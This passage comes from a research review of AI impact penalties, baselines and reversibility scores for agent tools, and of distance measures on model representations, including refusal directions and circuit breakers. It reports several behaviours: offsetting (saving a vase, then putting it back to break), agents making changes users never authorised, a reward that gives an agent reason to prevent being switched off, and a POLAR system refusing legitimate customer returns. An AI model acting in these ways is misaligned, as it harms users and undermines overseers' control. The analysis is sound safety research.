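|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns | more reward, 28% of the side effects | less reward, also few side effects |
| The same, with more green cells nearby | less reward, 63% of the side effects | less reward, fewer side effects |
| Remove red cells | similar reward, about 75% of the side effects | less reward, far fewer side effects |
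| Build grey patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 111% of the reward, 39% of the side effects | usually no reward at all |

The simple distance worked well against side effects when nothing moved by itself, but in the changing world it made the agent wander erratically. Attainable utility was the better compromise overall, though it was sensitive to its settings. In a separate set of runs on the first task, it left just over half of the side effects rather than 28 per cent. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked less well than one, which surprised the researchers because more goals had helped in the small worlds. When they raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

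The side-effect score is itself a distance that somebody chose. It uses the earth mover's distance to measure how far the green cells at the end are from where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing yellow cells adds nothing to the score. The test shows that a penalty can protect green cells without being defined in terms of them, but it could not have shown whether the agent wrecked something the score leaves out.

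Researchers have since built these penalties into larger designs. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes attainable utility preservation one of five ranked objectives for an agent that accepts correction. It ranks below deferring to people, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth, but above the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for a breach of the low-impact objective. This makes the choice of auxiliary goals more important, and Nayebi's proofs do not specify which goals to use. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, build a similar penalty from several evaluators' scores and adjust λ automatically to hold the rate of bad outcomes to a level the user chooses.

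### The case for a penalty without values

All these measures are appealing because the designer might not have to specify what people value. Turner and colleagues argue that the abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. For example, spilled paint hampers every goal that needs a clean factory floor, and breaking a machine hampers every goal that needs it. If they are right, an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified it.

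The experiments give this some support. If the goals were unrelated, we would expect to need an enormous number of random ones before any happened to protect the crate, but five were enough. Amodei and colleagues are wary of change in general because the present state of a place may already reflect what people want, which makes random disruptions more likely to do harm than good.

The argument works best for breakage. An agent in a room with an intact vase can leave it intact or break it, but once the vase is broken, the agent can reach only states where it is broken. Breaking the vase therefore removes options, even if the designer specifies no preference for whole vases over broken ones.

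The same calculation applies when the loss is welcome. A robot that destroys the last vial of a poison makes as many states unreachable as one that destroys the last vial of a medicine, if the state description treats the vials alike. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to supply information about what the vials do to people and which effect people want.

### The chemical plant

Lindner and colleagues make this objection using the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant. The system receives a reward for production and a penalty for the mass of waste the plant releases compared with an idle plant. Several reactions give the same product but different waste, some of it harmless, such as oxygen, and some of it toxic.

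Suppose one reaction releases 10 tonnes of oxygen a day and another releases 1 tonne of poison. Both earn a production reward of 100, minus a penalty of λ per tonne released, so the oxygen reaction scores 100 − 10λ and the poison reaction scores 100 − λ. The poison reaction scores higher at every λ above zero, so raising the penalty never makes the system prefer the oxygen. At λ = 100, shutting the plant scores just as well as releasing the poison. The owner gets the same output from both reactions, so the people downstream bear the harm of measuring waste by mass.

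They also point out that impact can be good. If the system found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, a penalty on change would discourage the system from using it. Armstrong and Levinstein had already conceded that they want low *negative* impact rather than low impact in general, and that nobody can define the negative impacts ahead of time. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) makes the strongest claim, that an agent can avoid side effects only if it understands the value of everything around it relative to its objective.

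That last claim is too strong, since the agents in the grid worlds avoided several side effects without that understanding. Defenders can also reply that mass is a poor measure of deviation. Poison in a river makes it harder to fish, farm and supply drinking water, while oxygen interferes with almost nothing, so a penalty based on attainable goals should penalize the poison more. Listing goals to keep possible also requires much less knowledge of people's values than fully describing what they want, because the goals don't have to be ranked or even good.

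### Which goals, and whose abilities

Whether this reply succeeds depends on the auxiliary goals. The penalty will detect the poison if those goals include catching healthy fish ten kilometres downstream, but not if they concern only the tanks and valves that the system controls, because the poison doesn't change the values of those goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in their SafeLife paper that an agent may have distant effects that do not show up in the values of its auxiliary goals.

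Random goals don't solve the problem, because someone must decide what to randomize over. In SafeLife, the team also tried a goal based on a random combination of the pixels in a shrunken image of the screen. It halved the side effects in the world with yellow cells but barely reduced them elsewhere. The goal from the trained network generally did better, but it depended on what happened to vary while the agent explored.

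Designers can pick relevant goals instead. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent first to handle vases, then to clean and then to make widgets, and using those goals to restrain it in a more ambitious job. That could work well in a factory, but it protects vases and widgets because someone thought to include them. Another proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein calls for a set of goals that covers more or less everything humans may care about. Designers wouldn't have to weight or rank these goals, so they would have less to specify than in a full account of human values, but they would still have to judge whose concerns to include.

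All three measures also record what the *agent* can do, which may differ from what the people around it can do. Suppose a robot puts the blind resident's cane on top of a cupboard and could fetch it again in 20 steps. In their SafeLife paper, Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can get from either state to the other within k steps, the value it can attain for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most 1 − γ^k of the largest possible value. With k = 20 and γ = 0.996, the figure from their grid worlds, that is less than 8 per cent. The resident, who doesn't know where the cane is and may be unable to reach it, loses almost all use of it.

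This mistake would be easy to make, because an agent can calculate its own options more readily than someone else's. A designer could add goals that depend on what the resident can do, but then has to decide which of the resident's abilities to include.

### What λ decides

Turner and colleagues suggest that λ can be loosely read as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward might be wrong. If so, λ is partly a factual matter, and a designer with a long record of past mistakes could estimate it. But λ also determines how much disturbance a given amount of task reward justifies, which a designer can't settle from any record of mistakes.

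Designers often start with a high λ, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this may not be safe. A designer could lower λ in a million small steps while the agent does nothing, and the next step could skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one. A safe range may not exist if any visible action by the agent has large effects.

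In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues chose a value for each penalty in each grid world by trying eight, ranging from 0.1 to 300, and keeping the one that scored best on a hidden measure of performance. That measure represented the designer's true preferences, including the preference for safe behavior. This is a reasonable way to find out how well a penalty can work at best. But the penalty is meant for designers who cannot write their preferences down, and they would have no such score to tune it with.

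Their 2020 paper uses a rule that needs no hidden score and sets λ as high as possible while the agent still completes its task, or earns at least 90 per cent of the reward in the approximate version. A designer can apply this rule without knowing anything about side effects, but it puts the task ahead of any damage the task makes unavoidable. If a delivery robot can reach a customer's door only by crossing a neighbour's flower bed, the rule lowers λ until the robot crosses the flower bed.

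## Baselines and reversibility in judging side effects

In the example of the child's toys, the baseline determined which changes counted against the robot. A poor baseline can also give an agent a reason to cause harm.

### Three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines:

- The **starting state** is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The **inaction baseline** is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
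- The **stepwise inaction baseline** is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

Under the starting-state baseline, the agent is penalized for every change, whoever caused it. In the sushi restaurant, this led agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty to take the diner's dish off the belt. Agents with either inaction baseline left it alone, since the diner would have eaten it even if the agent had done nothing.

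The inaction baseline fails when a belt is carrying a vase towards an edge where it will fall and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would soon have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent keeps being penalised for it. The agent does better if it collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. Researchers call this behaviour offsetting, and five of the eight penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline led to it. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised only once, when it lifts the vase and earns the reward, so it has no reason to put the vase back.

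In its simplest form, the stepwise baseline misses delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step, so the agent is not penalized. Vika (2020) describes the usual remedy, an inaction rollout, in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. The designer simulates the agent doing nothing from the actual state onward and from the baseline state onward, then compares the two futures. The agent is then penalized for the broken vase when it lets go of it.

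The remedy creates a new problem. In the version that Lindner and colleagues discuss, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door, so it has no reason to close it. Under the other two baselines, the agent keeps receiving a penalty for the open door until it closes it.

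An agent offsets when it undoes the effects of its own actions. This is harmful if it takes a vase off a conveyor belt to save it and then puts it back, but useful if it opens the front door to go out and then closes it. Lindner and colleagues explain that saving the vase is the purpose of the first task, while opening the door is only a means to completing the second. None of the three baselines (starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction) distinguishes effects that are the purpose of a task from effects that are only a means to it.

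Vika imagines an agent that accelerates a car along a straight road towards a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. The car will keep rolling unless the agent brakes. The stepwise baseline with rollouts penalizes the agent for the collision when it accelerates, even if it brakes later. Once the car is moving, the collision is the default outcome, so running the light adds no further penalty, and braking may add one. Under the inaction baseline, the car never started moving, so the agent has a reason to brake. But Lindner and colleagues point out that this baseline is also unsafe if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

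The table shows what each baseline gives the agent a reason to do, assuming a large enough penalty and rollouts in the last column.

| Situation | Starting state | No action since the start | No action at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on the belt | takes the diner's dish | leaves it | leaves it |
| Vase on the belt | saves it | saves it, then may put it back | saves it |
| Front door | closes it | closes it | leaves it open |
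| Car the agent set moving | brakes | brakes | no reason to brake |
| Car taken over at speed | brakes | no reason to brake | no reason to brake |

The starting-state baseline fails only in the sushi example, but similar cases are common in most places where people live and work, since people eat, move furniture and throw things away.

Vika prefers the inaction baseline, combined with a reward for every moment the task stays done. The agent would then lose reward if it put the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent rewarded for as long as the vase is safe has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. A reward large enough to stop such offsetting may also outweigh other harm that comes with the finished task, and some tasks have no finished state.

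### What counts as doing nothing

In the comments on the post, Vika argues that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. It is meant to filter out effects the agent did not cause. If someone dies while an agent is switched off in a warehouse, the death is not part of the agent's impact.

A baseline in which the AI does nothing can be defined in more than one way. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which the AI was never turned on, while Krakovna and colleagues compare it with one in which the agent is present but idle. Suppose a hospital buys a robot to bring patients water at night and dismisses the night assistant. If the hospital had never bought the robot, the assistant would have brought the water. If the robot stands idle, nobody brings any. A thirsty patient therefore counts as an effect of the robot under the first definition but not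 under the second. The choice of baseline depends on what the patient is entitled to expect, which no simulation of the ward can establish.

Formal definitions of harm also leave the choice of baseline open. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) measures harm against a default action and lets the practitioner choose that action. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) counts someone as harmed only if they end up below a default level of welfare, and describes choosing that level as the more complicated part. If a doctor prescribes a drug that works better than no treatment but less well than the standard one, the doctor harms the patient when the default is the standard treatment and helps when the default is no treatment.

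Some proposals use acceptable conduct as the baseline instead of inaction. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's idea of measuring an agent's performance against that of an agent that always hands the decision to a human. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as the baseline for a car. That would deal with the moving car, but someone has to define normal driving. If the baseline car keeps up with traffic at 10 miles an hour over the limit, the agent is not penalized for the extra danger to people crossing the road.

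### Whether the world as found reflects what people want

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) argues that people have already arranged the places where they live to suit themselves, which is a reason to use the starting state as a baseline. If a room is full of intact vases, its occupant has probably been taking care not to break them. A robot can therefore learn from the room preferences that its instructions leave out.

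Their algorithm assumes that a person called Alice acted in the room for T steps before the robot arrived. For each possible set of preferences θ, it calculates how likely Alice was to leave the room in the state s₀ that the robot finds:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

The sum runs over every sequence τ of states and actions that ends in s₀. The algorithm looks for the θ that makes s₀ most likely. The robot then pursues a weighted sum of Alice's inferred preferences and the instructions it was given.

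The starting state of an environment can reveal which changes are welcome, as well as which to avoid. In one simulated room, a toy train stops unless someone gives it a new battery. One battery was already gone and the train was running, so the robot inferred that Alice, the simulated human, wanted the train to keep running, and it delivered the other battery. Agents with a relative reachability penalty or a plain distance penalty treated using the battery as a side effect, and let the train stop when their instructions did not mention it. In a similar room, the plain penalty on distance from the starting state led the agent to break the train immediately by stepping on it, because a broken train stays where it is.

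Krakovna and colleagues expected the method to cause interference in changing environments, since it too relies on the starting state. It caused none with the moving train, because the algorithm could infer nothing about Alice's preferences from the train's position. However, the test environments were tiny, their features were written by hand, and the robot was given the rules in advance.

The method can miss preferences that Alice never had to act on. When the robot knew where Alice had started and a vase stood far from any route she would have taken, the robot learned almost nothing about the vase and broke it. Shah and colleagues also note that the algorithm would not infer that people want oxygen in the air, because human actions didn't put it there.

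A more serious objection is that the algorithm models all the occupants as one person, Alice. A home or workplace mostly reflects the wishes of those who had the money and authority to arrange it. Suppose an office has had three steps and no ramp at its entrance for 30 years. The owner could have built a ramp, but an employee who uses a wheelchair could not. If the algorithm gives Alice the owner's powers, it will infer that the occupants didn't want a ramp. A longer history can make this worse, because the inference grows stronger the longer Alice could have changed something and didn't.

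Shah and colleagues suggest that future work could model an environment as the product of several people with different goals but some shared preferences, such as not breaking vases. That would protect the vases, but the ramp would remain a problem, because the owner and the employee don't share a preference about it and the starting state reflects only the owner's.

### Counting effects on other people

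A designer can instead represent the other people directly. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add a term to the agent's reward when it finishes its task:

γ · Σ αᵢ · E[Vᵢ(s)]

Here Vᵢ(s) is how well person or agent i can expect to do from the final state s. E averages over the acting agent's beliefs about i's goals, and γ discounts the future as before. The "caring coefficient" αᵢ sets how much i counts. Unlike relative reachability, this term could reflect that a blind resident can no longer find the cane, even if the robot could easily fetch it.

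In one example, the shortest path to an exit crosses someone's garden, and the gardener loses 20 points each time someone trespasses. With a coefficient of 0 on the gardener's points, the agent walks through the garden. With a coefficient of 1, it takes a longer path. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence that keeps out the next person, because another trespass would count as a loss of 200 points. That person has to take the longer path too.

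The way the agent combines people's interests matters as much as the coefficients. In another example, the agent decides where to leave a doll for the next player, who loses a point for every step. If the agent maximises the average outcome, it leaves the doll close to most players. If it maximises the worst outcome, it leaves the doll where the furthest player has the shortest possible walk. If it counts only losses relative to the starting state, it leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would make things worse for one player. This last rule protects whoever was near the doll at the start, however far away the others are.

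Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different people's rewards may be on very different scales and that suitable coefficients may be hard to find. If the gardener's loss were recorded as 200 instead of 20, a coefficient of 1 would be enough to get the fence built. They also warn that someone could deliberately set the coefficients to harm people. Still, if a designer writes down a coefficient of zero for the gardener, the gardener can see that choice and dispute it.

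### Reversibility as a distance

People often accept a side effect if someone can easily undo it. The simple penalty 1 − R(s; b) from the earlier work on reachability expresses this as a distance, because it grows with the number of steps needed to return from the current state s to the baseline b. If γ is below 1, the penalty meets every condition for a metric except symmetry, since a robot can break a vase in one step but may never be able to put it back together.

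The number of steps to a state is a poor measure of effort. Krakovna and colleagues note that reachability ignores how much reward a step loses, so a state one step away counts as close even if that step loses a lot. Reachability also ignores who bears the loss. For example, a robot might be able to replace a broken vase by ordering another at its owner's expense.

The same questions arise for software agents that send emails, edit files and book flights. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if nobody can compensate for it or if compensation costs too much. The second condition depends on who pays, since a £90 rebooking fee may be trivial for a company but prohibitive for a passenger. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) classify sending an email as something nobody can take back. The only change to the mailbox is an added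 message, but the recipients have read it.

### Five classes of undoing

In *Can You Undo It?* (November 2026), Waghmare and Sufi sort 536 tools for AI agents into five classes. The counts below are based on their draft labels.

| Class | What recovery takes | Tools | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | nothing has changed | 333 | act |
| R1, restorable | the agent can restore the earlier state exactly | 31 | act, then notify |
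| R2, compensable | a known step leads to an accepted equivalent at a limited cost | 18 | ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | no recall or compensation is possible | 115 | never act alone |

An action counts as restorable only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the party that acted can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Publishing a salary list is therefore not restorable, even if there is a backup.

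For R2, the "accepted equivalent" only has to be acceptable to the party whose authority the agent uses. Suppose an agent cancels a meeting by mistake and reinstates it an hour later. The organiser may be satisfied, but an attendee who has meanwhile given up a childcare place may not be. The classes also give little indication of how large a harm is. A published private phone number and a published typing error both count as R4 once outsiders have read them. Waghmare and Sufi say that their classes do not replace an assessment of severity.

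Their tests also show why returning to the starting state can be the wrong goal. In eight cases, an agent edited a file that someone else then changed, and restoring the old copy erased the other person's work every time. A more careful procedure removed only the agent's edit in the four cases where the agent and the other person had changed different paragraphs, and left the file alone where they had changed the same line. Restoring the old copy was a perfect recovery when measured from the starting state, but it went wrong in the same way as the agent that took the diner's sushi.

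To check the labels, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148 of them. The rating matched the draft label for 75 tools, was higher for 67 and lower for six. The disagreement was greatest for the tools labelled restorable, where Sufi gave 30 of the 31 a higher class. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might have seen the change. For example, if a change incidentally notifies someone, the scheme classifies it by how easily the agent can reverse the change, but a reviewer who also counts the notification may choose a higher class.

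The check was not independent, because Sufi is a co-author and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the 148 tools, and AI had also helped draft the original labels. Waghmare and Sufi therefore say that the match rate measures neither accuracy nor agreement between independent raters, and does not prove the scheme invalid. They also acknowledge that labels can go out of date and that the boundary between deliberate disclosure and incidental notification needs clearer guidance. The review is better evidence of where the definition of "undoable" is unclear than of how many tools are mislabeled.

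### A numerical price for each loss

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) assigns numbers instead of classes. Before a customer-service agent acts, the system looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the action. A person called the curator describes in advance how to undo each tool's effects.

| How the action can be undone | Score |
|---|---|
| another tool reverses it exactly | w |
| it is reversible while some condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
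| another tool partly makes up for it | w · (1 − loss) |
| it uses something up for good | 0 |
| it has an effect outside the system | 0 |

The weight w is the curator's confidence in the description. The loss, which is at least 0 and less than 1, measures what remains after the repair, such as a cancellation fee. The sequence gets the lowest score among its steps, and the system blocks the action if that score is below 0.80.

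The score combines the curator's uncertainty about a repair with the loss the repair causes. A repair with no loss that the curator is 80 per cent confident about scores 0.80, and so does a repair with a loss of 0.20 that the curator is certain about. Because the score is set by the weakest step, ten repairs that each have a loss of 0.15 score the same as one such repair, just as the l-infinity norm ignores all but the largest entry.

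The curator rates fees, audit-trail entries and delays in days on one scale from 0 to 1, which sets an exchange rate between them. Kang and colleagues tried 58 combinations of these weights for one model, and its average task reward changed by at most 0.053, within the margin of error. This suggests that the model's task performance doesn't depend much on the exact weights, at least close to the chosen ones. The reward doesn't measure whether the weights are fair to the person who pays the fee.

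The threshold matters more. In the airline tasks, 37 per cent of logged decisions had at least one option that passed at 0.80, but only 18 per cent had one at 0.85. In the retail tasks, every logged decision had one at both thresholds.

POLAR also blocked many actions that customers may legitimately have wanted. With one model, it refused 150 times to process returns of delivered goods, because a return has effects outside the system. That model's average reward on retail tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent labels for which blocked actions were harmful, and that the score measures neither overall safety nor whether the user authorised the action. On the airline tasks, with the model they tested, a version that blocked almost every change did about as well as the full system, so the benefit there may have come from refusing more often.

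The system treats refusal as safe, as a designer does when choosing inaction as the baseline. But if a customer's shoes don't fit and the return period ends tonight, refusal is the irreversible outcome, because the customer can't return them tomorrow.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the user's authorisation as the reference point instead. In 15.2 per cent of runs across 201 office tasks and 11 leading models, agents made changes the user had not authorised. By this standard the return could go ahead, since the customer asked for it. But a manager can also authorise an email that tells the whole office about a colleague's illness, and the colleague has no say. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends giving people who never used the agent a way to challenge what it did, so that a customer without access to an employee's software can still have a record corrected. This would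 help someone whose address is wrong in a database, but not the colleague, because the office would still know about the illness.

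## Distances between a model's internal representations

Unlike impact penalties, which compare states of the world, some other safety methods compare states inside a model. Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, called its representation, which it passes to the next layer. LPIPS and the latent safety filters for robots depend on these representations. People choose the distance measure, the examples and the threshold, though these choices may be less obvious than the choice of a norm on pixels because training produces the numbers. The scale of those numbers also sometimes depends on chance during training.

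Engineers use these distances in several ways. They flag an input as unfamiliar if its representation lies far from those of the training data. They look for the direction in which representations shift when a model is about to refuse a request, then shift the representations along it. During further training, they keep some representations close to where they were and move others away. They also check whether a model represents as similar the things that people consider similar. Much of this work assumes that concepts correspond to directions. According to the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), this is roughly true of many abstract concepts, but not all.

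### One question, three nearest neighbours

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists x and y and ignores their lengths:

cos(x, y) = (x1·y1 + … + xn·yn) / (‖x‖ · ‖y‖)

The numerator is the dot product, and ‖x‖ is the l2 norm of x. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Many people use 1 − cos(x, y) as a distance, but it isn't a metric, because two different lists that point the same way are at distance 0. It also violates the triangle inequality, since two lists at a right angle are at distance 1, while two steps of 45 degrees between them add up to only 0.59.

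Euclidean distance is the l2 norm of the difference, so it does depend on length. Mahalanobis distance also takes account of how the data vary:

d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − y))

C is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. If the numbers are uncorrelated, the distance scales each one by its standard deviation, as with the household damage bill.

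Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot treats each new question like the most similar one on file. One new question has the representation (3, 1). Across all questions, the two numbers are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 4 and 0.5.

| Question on file | Representation | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the chatbot refused | (6, 2) | 1.00 | 3.16 | 2.14 |
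| One it answered | (3, 2) | 0.96 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| One it passed to a pharmacist | (5, 1) | 0.99 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

The system refuses the customer's question under cosine similarity, answers it under Euclidean distance and refers it to a pharmacist under Mahalanobis distance. The table doesn't show which result is right. That depends on whether vector length carries meaning in this model, and on whether a difference matters less because such differences are common.

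### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained on road scenes will also give a label to a photograph of a sofa, often with high confidence. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, describe a common way to catch such inputs:

1. Compute the average representation of each class in the training data.
2. Compute one covariance matrix for all classes, from how far the examples lie from their own class average.
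3. Find the smallest Mahalanobis distance from the new input to any class average.
4. Reject the input if that distance exceeds a cut-off. In tests, researchers usually choose a cut-off that accepts 95 per cent of familiar inputs.

The method works much better for some networks than for others. In one test, 58 per cent of unfamiliar pictures passed as familiar with one strong classifier, compared with 31 per cent for a similar one. Müller and Hein traced the problem to the lengths of the representations. Short ones tended to look familiar whatever the picture showed, which explains why plain black images often passed. Scaling every representation to length 1 before measuring distances improved detection consistently across 44 models, but the best result on the same test still let 18 per cent of unfamiliar pictures pass. The original weakness was a technical fault, since nobody meant a black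 image to count as familiar.

The shared covariance matrix can cause a different problem. Suppose 99 per cent of a hospital's training scans show adults and 1 per cent show children, and the scans vary in only one direction around their group's average, with a variance of 1 for adults and 9 for children. The shared variance is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 9 = 1.08, close to the adults' variance. A cut-off that accepts 95 per cent of all scans then rejects about 5 per cent of the adults' scans and half of the children's. If rejected scans wait for a radiologist, children will wait far more often than adults.

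A separate covariance matrix for each group would remove the difference, but estimating each matrix takes a lot of data. With 1,024 numbers in a representation, each matrix has more than 500,000 distinct entries, and the hospital may have only a few hundred scans of children.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) reject the whole approach in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, because a representation can be close to the training data even when the input is new. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its representations of the two animals overlapped. Mahalanobis distance rated a dog as less familiar than a picture from the known classes only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

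Li and colleagues also found that measuring distance on only the most informative features improved detection of unfamiliar images by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the features that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images did worse on others, so a designer has to decide which kinds matter most to detect. For example, a hospital that tunes its detector to catch blurred scans may miss scans of patients with unusual implants.

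### Axes that can stretch without changing a prediction

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found models in which cosine similarity is partly arbitrary. They studied recommender systems, which learn a list of numbers, or embedding, for every user and every item, such as a film. The argument has these steps:

1. The system predicts a user's interest in a film from the dot product of their embeddings.
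2. If we multiply the first number of every film by 3 and divide the first number of every user by 3, all the dot products stay the same.
3. A training objective that depends only on those products has no reason to prefer either version.
4. The cosine between two films depends only on the films' numbers, so it does change.
5. Its value is therefore partly an accident of training.

If a model represents two films as (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a user as (2, 1), its predictions for that user are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the films is 0. Multiplying the films' first number by 3 and dividing the user's by 3 gives films (3, 1) and (3, −1) and a user (2/3, 1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine is now 0.8. If we instead divide the films' first number by 3 and multiply the user's by 3, the cosine is −0.8. The films can thus look unrelated, alike or nearly opposite without any user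 getting a different recommendation. Steck and colleagues show that in one extreme but permitted case, every item is similar only to itself.

Another common objective penalises the sizes of the user and item embeddings separately. This determines their scale, because enlarging one set and shrinking the other changes the total penalty. The cosine similarities are then unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of similarity. Their proofs cover only linear models, but the researchers expect similar or worse problems in deep networks.

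*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the result but attributes it to the training objective. Training that keeps every embedding at length 1 removes the freedom to stretch an axis, because stretching usually changes the lengths. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the accidental stretching has already changed their directions. At length 1, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so both rank neighbours identically. Many models that match images or sentences are already trained with embeddings of length 1.

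The remedy works for most large collections, but Bouhsine's proof that it always works omits the case where stretching one axis compensates for shrinking another. At length 1, the two films are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). If we multiply their first numbers by 1.22 and their second by 0.71, they become (0.87, 0.50) and (0.87, −0.50). Both still have length 1, but their cosine has risen from 0 to 0.5. Adding a film at (1, 0) rules out this rescaling, because that film's length would become 1.22.

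### Angles in a language model

The last step of a language model has the same freedom. The model computes one list for the text so far and has another for each possible next word, and the dot product of the two determines how likely that word is. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, we can transform all the word lists with any invertible matrix and make a compensating change to the text lists, and every probability stays the same even though the angles between the word lists can change.

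Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, therefore propose a different inner product, the operation that defines lengths and angles. They start from concepts that can vary independently, such as whether a word is male or female and whether it is English or French. The directions for such concepts, they argue, should be perpendicular. Their inner product has the form

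⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ M y

where M is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word lists, so the resulting distance between words is a Mahalanobis distance. Suppose the direction from male to female is (1, 0) and the direction from English to French is (1, 1). Their ordinary cosine is 0.71. Under the inner product x1y1 − x1y2 − x2y1 + 2x2y2, they are perpendicular.

Any two directions are perpendicular under some inner product, unless they lie along the same line. Park and colleagues use the same M for every pair, so their results could have come out otherwise, but perpendicular directions are still weak evidence that they have found the model's own geometry. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha and colleagues argue that such results are trivial in spaces with many dimensions. They found the same pattern in random, untrained word lists after the covariance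 adjustment.

The ordinary angles between concepts may not be entirely accidental either. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* presents a simplified model in which the usual training method tends to make independent concepts almost perpendicular under the ordinary dot product, although the training objective doesn't require this.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that whether an angle is meaningful also depends on where in the model it is measured. A language model weights earlier words by taking dot products between lists of numbers called queries and keys. We can transform all the queries and make a compensating change to the keys without changing the model's output, so the cosine between two keys is partly arbitrary. This transformation doesn't change the residual stream, the running list of numbers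 that each layer reads and adds to, so it doesn't affect angles measured there.

The KeyDiff method saves memory by using cosines between keys to decide which parts of a long text to drop. Two models that otherwise give identical answers could therefore drop different words when using KeyDiff. If the text is a medical record, one might lose the line about a penicillin allergy.

Yao and colleagues concede that developers have one particular model, whose geometry is a fact regardless of the geometry of equivalent models. A safety filter that works on that model still works even if a rescaled equivalent would need a different cut-off. Problems arise when someone applies the same cut-off to a retrained model or uses the distance to explain how models in general work.

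Researchers estimate the direction for refusal by subtracting a model's average representation of harmless requests from its average representation of harmful ones. As Yao and colleagues note, an influential study both added this difference to the model's representations, where its length matters, and removed its direction from them, where length is irrelevant. Both interventions worked, but this does not establish that there is a single object called "the refusal direction". *How Alignment Routes* (2026) also cites evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal along distinct directions. Researchers who score how strongly a model's representations point towards refusal, as *RAS* (2026) does, therefore need to test separately whether the model also refuses harmless requests.

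### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, use two of these measures to train a model. Language models learn to refuse harmful requests, but people find ways around the refusals. Circuit breakers are meant to disrupt the internal process that writes harmful text, however the request is worded. The method compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original, and combines two losses, which are quantities that training tries to reduce:

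L_harmful = max(0, cos(original, new))

L_harmless = ‖original − new‖

"Original" and "new" are the representations of the same text in the two models. The first loss applies to harmful examples and falls to zero when the new representation is perpendicular to the original. The second applies to harmless examples and is zero only if the new representations are identical to the original ones. Nearly all the weight is on the first loss at the start of training, and the two have equal weight by the end.

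Suppose the original representation is (3, 4).

| New representation | Loss if the example is harmful | Loss if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), unchanged | 1 | 0 |
| (6, 8), twice as long | 1 | 5 |
| (−4, 3), perpendicular | 0 | 7.07 |
| (−3, −4), opposite | 0 | 10 |

Doubling a representation's length counts as no change for a harmful example and as a large change for a harmless one. This asymmetry is sensible because the designers want harmless behaviour to stay exactly as it was, while for harmful text they want to destroy the original direction and don't care what replaces it. Zou and colleagues tried other losses and found the cosine loss more stable, so they chose it largely for technical reasons. They did not control the lengths of the disrupted representations, which often grew dramatically.

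The two sets of examples determine what the method treats as harmful and what it tries to preserve, because neither formula defines harm. "Perpendicular" means only that the model no longer computes what it used to. In 4,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, so almost any scrambling will make a representation nearly perpendicular to the original.

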